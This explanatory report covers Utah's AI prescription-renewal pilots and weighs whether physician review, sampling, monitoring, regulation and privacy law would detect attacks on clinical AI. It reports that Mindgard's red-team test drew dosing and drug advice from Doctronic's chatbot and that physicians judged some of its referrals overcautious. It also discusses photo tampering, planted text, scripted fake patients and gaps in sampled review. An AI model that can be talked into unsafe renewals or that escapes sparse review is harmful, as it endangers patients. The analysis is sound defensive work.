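Doctronic's monitoring plans are public because the company needed permission from a state. Its chatbot answers health questions, and in Utah its AI may also renew existing prescriptions. The state agreed not to enforce certain licensing rules for a year, and the company accepted limits on what the AI may do, reviews by physicians and monthly reports. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out how a renewal works:

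1. An outside company verifies the patient's identity.
2. The patient photographs an old prescription label or the pill bottle, and the AI reads the name, drug and dose from the picture.
3. The software looks up the patient's prescriptions in Surescripts, a network that connects American doctors and pharmacies. If it finds a more recent prescription, for example with a different dose, a physician takes over.
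4. The AI asks about the patient's condition, side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health.
5. If the renewal fits the guidelines, the software sends it to the pharmacy, marked as coming from an AI. Otherwise a physician decides. The pharmacist can also refer any renewal to a physician.

The Surescripts lookup is a good defence against attacks, although the agreement doesn't present it as one. If someone edited the photograph to show a higher dose, the photograph wouldn't match a record that the patient can't change. The patient's answers about side effects or recent bleeding have no second source to check them against.

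Doctronic also promises to log every decision point and to have a language model review every conversation. Its software is meant to check in real time for advice that departs from medical guidelines and to flag dangerous drug interactions. The agreement requires integrity checks on the software, which could reveal that someone had altered a file. These measures cover several places where an attack might leave traces. However, the plan describes conversation monitoring as a way to catch invented statements and maintain quality. A reviewing model with those instructions may well pass a conversation in which a patient has talked the AI into a plausible renewal.

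The company's monthly report must include the number of accepted and refused requests, how often physicians agreed with the AI, complaints, harm to patients, and a random sample of redacted excerpts. It doesn't have to include attempts to manipulate the system, though the state can ask for any other relevant information. As a result, the report might not show failed attempts to trick the AI.

Someone who misled the system could do serious harm, even though the agreement excludes controlled substances. Five of the 192 entries on the approved list are drugs that prevent blood clots, including apixaban and rivaroxaban. Renewing one of these for a patient who has started to bleed could be fatal. The list also included a headache remedy containing butalbital. This barbiturate can cause dependence, so some patients have a motive to mislead the system. Slides that the State of Utah later prepared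 for its medical board mention the removal of one drug.

### Who reviews the prescriptions, and how soon?

In autumn 2026 a second company, Nolla Health, began issuing new prescriptions in Utah with AI. These are limited to creams and other topical treatments for acne that isn't severe. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a review in three stages, much like the one in Doctronic's agreement:

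| Physician review | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| Every prescription, before it goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Every prescription, afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | 500 patients, reviewed daily |
| A sample, afterwards | 5% to 10%, reviewed monthly | Share not stated, reviewed weekly |

Accounts of Doctronic's stages differ. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that physicians check the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication, while Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second stage as a 10% sample. The difference matters for detection. If an attack affected 10 of the 1,000 patients in the second stage, physicians who reviewed every case would see all ten, but a 10% sample would have a 35% chance of including none of them.

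The final stage offers much less protection against rare attacks. If an attacker manipulated one renewal a month, a sample of 5% to 10% would take 10 to 20 months on average to include one, and the agreement lasts only 12 months. Nolla's weekly reviews would shorten the wait for results but would not raise the chance of picking a manipulated case, which depends on the sample size.

Seven months into the pilot, Doctronic was still in the first stage, with a physician approving each renewal. Fierce Healthcare reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed 91% of the time. In the other cases the physician asked for more information, and a second physician looked at that request. At least one of the two approved the renewal in 97% of cases.

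This level of disagreement could hide a small attack. Physicians would normally object to about 18 of 200 recommended renewals, and chance could move that number up or down by about 4. An attack that changed 1% of the recommendations would add at most two objections. The agreement rate would hardly change, so staff would have to read the objections and look for a common feature.

A second physician examined cases in which the first had hesitated, and usually found the hesitation unnecessary. The published figures give no sign that anyone rechecked the renewals the first physician had approved, which is where a successful manipulation would be. Both physicians also relied on the information the AI had gathered, so a patient's lie or a missing answer about bleeding could have misled them.

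The reviewing physicians work for Doctronic, so the state has begun an independent evaluation, a sensible precaution after the Practice Fusion case. How the company uses the results will also need watching. When the AI declined a renewal and referred the case for clinical reasons, physicians found it overly cautious 31% of the time, and co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can adjust the system to approve more. Fewer unnecessary referrals would save time, but each referral also gives a physician a chance to notice something wrong.

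Doctronic also plans to feed clinical outcomes back into the AI's training, so anyone who can falsify those outcomes could influence the model. The stages of review depend on how many patients have used the system, regardless of the model's version. A tampered version introduced in the final stage could reach patients before a physician had reviewed any of its decisions, unless the state ordered a new round of full review.

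Nolla's system has less room for manipulation. It uses photographs of the face and structured data to choose from treatment plans that physicians approved beforehand, so it can't invent a prescription. The company reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations. Practising physicians, dermatologists, government officials and other interested parties reviewed the design before approval. ASCO AI in Oncology mentions no security test, and a photograph can contain planted text. The worst result would probably be the wrong acne cream, so a weakness here would be far less dangerous than one in a system that renews blood thinners.

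### The medical board and the security test

*Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (Axios, March 2026) reported that the security firm Mindgard had manipulated Doctronic's AI into spreading conspiracy theories about vaccines, tripling a patient's dose of the opioid OxyContin and recommending methamphetamine as a treatment. The researchers had alerted Doctronic in January and said the flaws were still there.

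Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle replied in MedCity News (2026) that Mindgard had produced unsafe text in a single session, which doesn't authorise a prescription or affect other users. He added that the Utah system can't prescribe controlled substances or change a dose. A fixed rule outside the language model would therefore stop the OxyContin prescription whatever the model wrote. The rule wouldn't stop the renewal of a permitted drug if a patient persuaded the AI to approve a request it should have refused. Mindgard's published examples don't show whether that persuasion would work.

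The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledged the test in a status update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The office judged that the pilot's safeguards substantially limit the likelihood of harm "to typical users". But the safety of typical users is only part of the question, because they don't include people who attack the system to obtain unsuitable drugs or patients whose photographs or records someone else has altered.

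The update also states that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident in about three months. Where physicians and the AI had disagreed, Doctronic rated the risk as minor to moderate. A physician still had to approve each request at that stage, so the record doesn't show how the AI would have performed without supervision.

On 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot immediately. Board members had learned of the agreement only after the system was in use, although Doctronic's proposal had promised to share performance results with them. They argued that every prescription renewal requires a new clinical judgement, because the patient may have developed side effects or started another drug that interacts with the one being renewed. Without that judgement, some patients could stay on outdated treatment for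 months or years.

The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a physician was still approving every renewal. They invited the board to help review agreement rates and referrals, and said the state could change or cancel the pilot at any time. The two sides later set up a joint working group.

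Neither letter mentions manipulation, although Axios had published Mindgard's results nearly seven weeks earlier. The board worried about what the AI might overlook, and the state pointed to the questions the AI has to ask and the physicians who check its decisions. But an AI could ask every required question and usually agree with the physicians, yet still be easy to trick.

Utah has since tightened its procedure. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, outside evaluators will review new proposals on both clinical and technical grounds. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Commerce News & Announcements* announced partnerships with such evaluators in October 2026, together with the new pilots. These evaluators could help most with detecting attacks by repeating Mindgard's kind of test on the system that actually issues prescriptions and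 publishing the results.

It is less clear who would pay for an injury. TechTarget cites a commentary by Michelle Mello of Stanford, who finds the contract vague about Doctronic's accountability if the AI's prescribing errors injure patients. Doctronic has malpractice insurance that covers the AI, according to Becker's Hospital Review. An insurer that has to pay for injuries from manipulated prescriptions would have a good reason to demand security tests, but only if the contract clearly covers such cases.

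### Would anyone hear of a real attack?

Several kinds of event are easy to confuse with a confirmed attack on clinical AI. Mindgard's test and the military exercise were demonstrations, and no patient received a drug because of them. Practice Fusion and the nurse in Miami did interfere with patients' care, but neither case involved a language model. The hidden prompts Microsoft found were real attempts to influence AI assistants, but Microsoft didn't establish that they changed anyone's treatment. Most reported break-ins at hospitals are data thefts, which don't necessarily change the model output a doctor sees.

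A lack of confirmed cases would still be weak evidence that attacks don't happen. The public learns of an attack only if someone notices the harm, investigates it as an attack and publishes the finding. Suppose, using invented figures, that hospitals notice half of all attacks, look for tampering in a fifth of the cases they notice, and publish half of what they confirm. Each attack then has a 5% chance of becoming public. If ten hospitals were attacked in a year, there would be a 60% chance that none of the attacks became public. If each attack instead had a 50% chance of becoming public, that figure would be about 0.1%.

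Gaps in reporting rules make attacks on clinical AI more likely to go unreported. American hospitals have to notify patients and the government when someone gains improper access to health data. A forged discharge letter that changes an AI summary may expose no data, so it might not count as a breach. Manufacturers have to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths and serious injuries linked to medical devices, but many AI tools aren't legally devices. An attack on such a tool could harm a patient without triggering either report.

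### Tools inside and outside the rules

Since 2023, section 524B of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has required companies seeking to sell an internet-connected medical device to give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing security weaknesses after sale and a list of the device's software components. In January 2025, the FDA also published non-binding draft guidance on devices that contain AI. It lists data poisoning as a threat and recommends plans for monitoring performance in use. Abtahi and colleagues conclude from their own assessment that regulators rarely require tests of how well clinical AI resists attacks.

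These rules do not cover much of the software hospitals use. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, a program that supports a clinician's decision is not a device if it meets certain conditions. For example, it must not analyse medical images, and the clinician must be able to independently review the basis for its recommendations. Administrative and record-keeping software can also be excluded. A program that summarises discharge letters may therefore need no FDA approval, even though a summary that omits a blood thinner could lead to a patient's death.

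The exemption for decision support relies on doctors being able to recognise bad advice by examining the reasons for it. That may be a fair assumption for ordinary errors, but it is a poor one for attacks, because a manipulated model can also give false reasons. Almost none of the physicians in Barrit and colleagues' experiment suspected manipulation.

Utah's pilots don't fit clearly into either category. The FDA declined to comment on Doctronic and said the matter was outside its purview, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Lowell Schiller, a former chief counsel of the agency, thought it might leave the matter to the states or step in later. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's system raises the question of whether it is a medical device that needs federal review. A state can waive its own rules but not federal ones. If neither the state nor the FDA requires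 a security test, patients depend on the company or outsiders like Mindgard to do one.

The European Union's AI Act is more explicit about attacks. For high-risk systems, Article 15 calls for measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained models and inputs designed to cause mistakes. Article 72 requires suppliers to collect and analyse data on how these systems perform throughout their lifetime. Most reports of injuries from medical devices still fall under the existing device rules, which generally give suppliers 15 days to report a serious incident and 10 days if a patient has died.

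These duties don't yet bind the makers of medical devices. The Act, adopted in 2024, was due to apply to AI in medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to as late as August 2028. Among medical devices, the high-risk category covers only those that need an outside body's approval before sale. Software in the lowest risk class, and software that isn't a medical device, can fall outside it.

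Software that summarises consultations is more likely to come under a regulator's supervision in Britain than in the United States. In guidance published in April 2025, NHS England advised that software that only transcribes consultations is probably not a medical device, but that software that uses generative AI to summarise them probably is. Since June 2025, manufacturers of medical devices in Great Britain have also had stronger duties to monitor their products in use and report serious incidents. But if a summary leaves out a blood thinner and the patient is harmed, the duty to report helps only after someone has connected the injury to the software.

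### Does privacy law hinder detection?

Abtahi and colleagues argue that the US health privacy law HIPAA and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) may help hide data poisoning by restricting the comparisons across patients and hospitals that would reveal it. In one of their scenarios, a group spends between $50,000 and $200,000 on fake patients, who visit doctors and recite scripted histories so that false information enters the records. Each visit looks normal, so only comparing many visits would reveal the script.

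In the US, HIPAA lets a hospital use patient records without individual consent for its own "health care operations", which include assessing and improving quality. HIPAA's security rules also require hospitals to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic health data. A hospital can therefore compare summaries with letters, count missing drugs or search for repeated histories in its own records, and if it doesn't, privacy law is probably not the main reason.

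The GDPR is more demanding, but it also permits such work. It allows the use of health data to provide and manage care and, where EU or national law provides for it, to ensure the quality and safety of care and medical devices. Hospitals may collect only the data they need and can't keep it indefinitely. This limit on storage could hinder an investigation if a hospital deletes the model's inputs and outputs after one month and the attack is discovered after six. A hospital could keep security logs for longer if it explains why it needs them and limits who may read them.

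Under its agreement, Doctronic keeps patient data only as long as it needs them for care and quality checks, and it removes personal details from the excerpts it sends to the state. Redaction protects patients, and a reader could still recognise a manipulative conversation. But the state might not be able to tell if the same person had tried to manipulate the system under several accounts. Doctronic could, because it verifies every patient's identity.

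The argument is much stronger where several hospitals must work together. Under HIPAA, a hospital can generally share identifiable records with another for quality checks only if both have treated the patient. If the fake patients in Abtahi and colleagues' scenario each visited a different hospital, no single hospital would see the pattern. Hospitals can share records more freely after removing identifying details, but this makes it harder to notice that two suspicious patients are the same person. The problem is greatest when hospitals train a model together without showing each other their data, because nobody else can inspect the records of a hospital that is poisoning the model.

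Many useful comparisons don't need individual records. Fifty hospitals could combine their CUSUM charts by exchanging monthly counts of patients and missed cases. Counts for very small groups can identify someone, so a hospital may have to withhold them or pool several months of data. That would slow detection for the groups in which an attack is hardest to see, but it is a much smaller obstacle than a ban on sharing.

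### Which methods are in use?

The methods with the best evidence of use in care are mostly ones that hospitals and suppliers introduced to catch ordinary errors. Some could also catch attacks, but a hospital's use of a method doesn't show that anyone has tested it against attacks.

| Method | Evidence of use in care | What it is used for |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring results | 79% of US hospitals with predictive AI monitor at least some of it | Accuracy, bias and drift |
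| Testing a model on clinical tasks | 82% of the same hospitals check accuracy | Ordinary errors |
| Review of every output by a physician | First stage of both Utah pilots | Clinical errors |
| Comparison with a second source | Doctronic compares labels with Surescripts | Outdated or incorrect prescriptions |
| Fixed rules about drugs | Common in prescribing software | Dangerous doses and combinations |
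| Review by a second language model | Doctronic promises it for every conversation | Quality and invented statements |
| Integrity checks on software | Doctronic's agreement requires them | Altered software and data |
| Attack tests by people | Mindgard's test of Doctronic and the US military's exercise | Finding weaknesses, not watching for attacks in progress |
| Probes of the internal state | Anthropic uses them in its products, but not specifically for care | Prompt injection |
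| Descriptions of the internal state | Laboratory tests only | None yet |
| Scanning weights for backdoors | Laboratory tests only | None yet |
| Screening letters and documents for planted text | Laboratory tests, mostly on exam questions and general text | None yet |
| Searching summaries for omissions | Tests on past hospital stays | Ordinary omissions |
| Comparing many models | A demonstration with invented cases | Bias and uncertainty |
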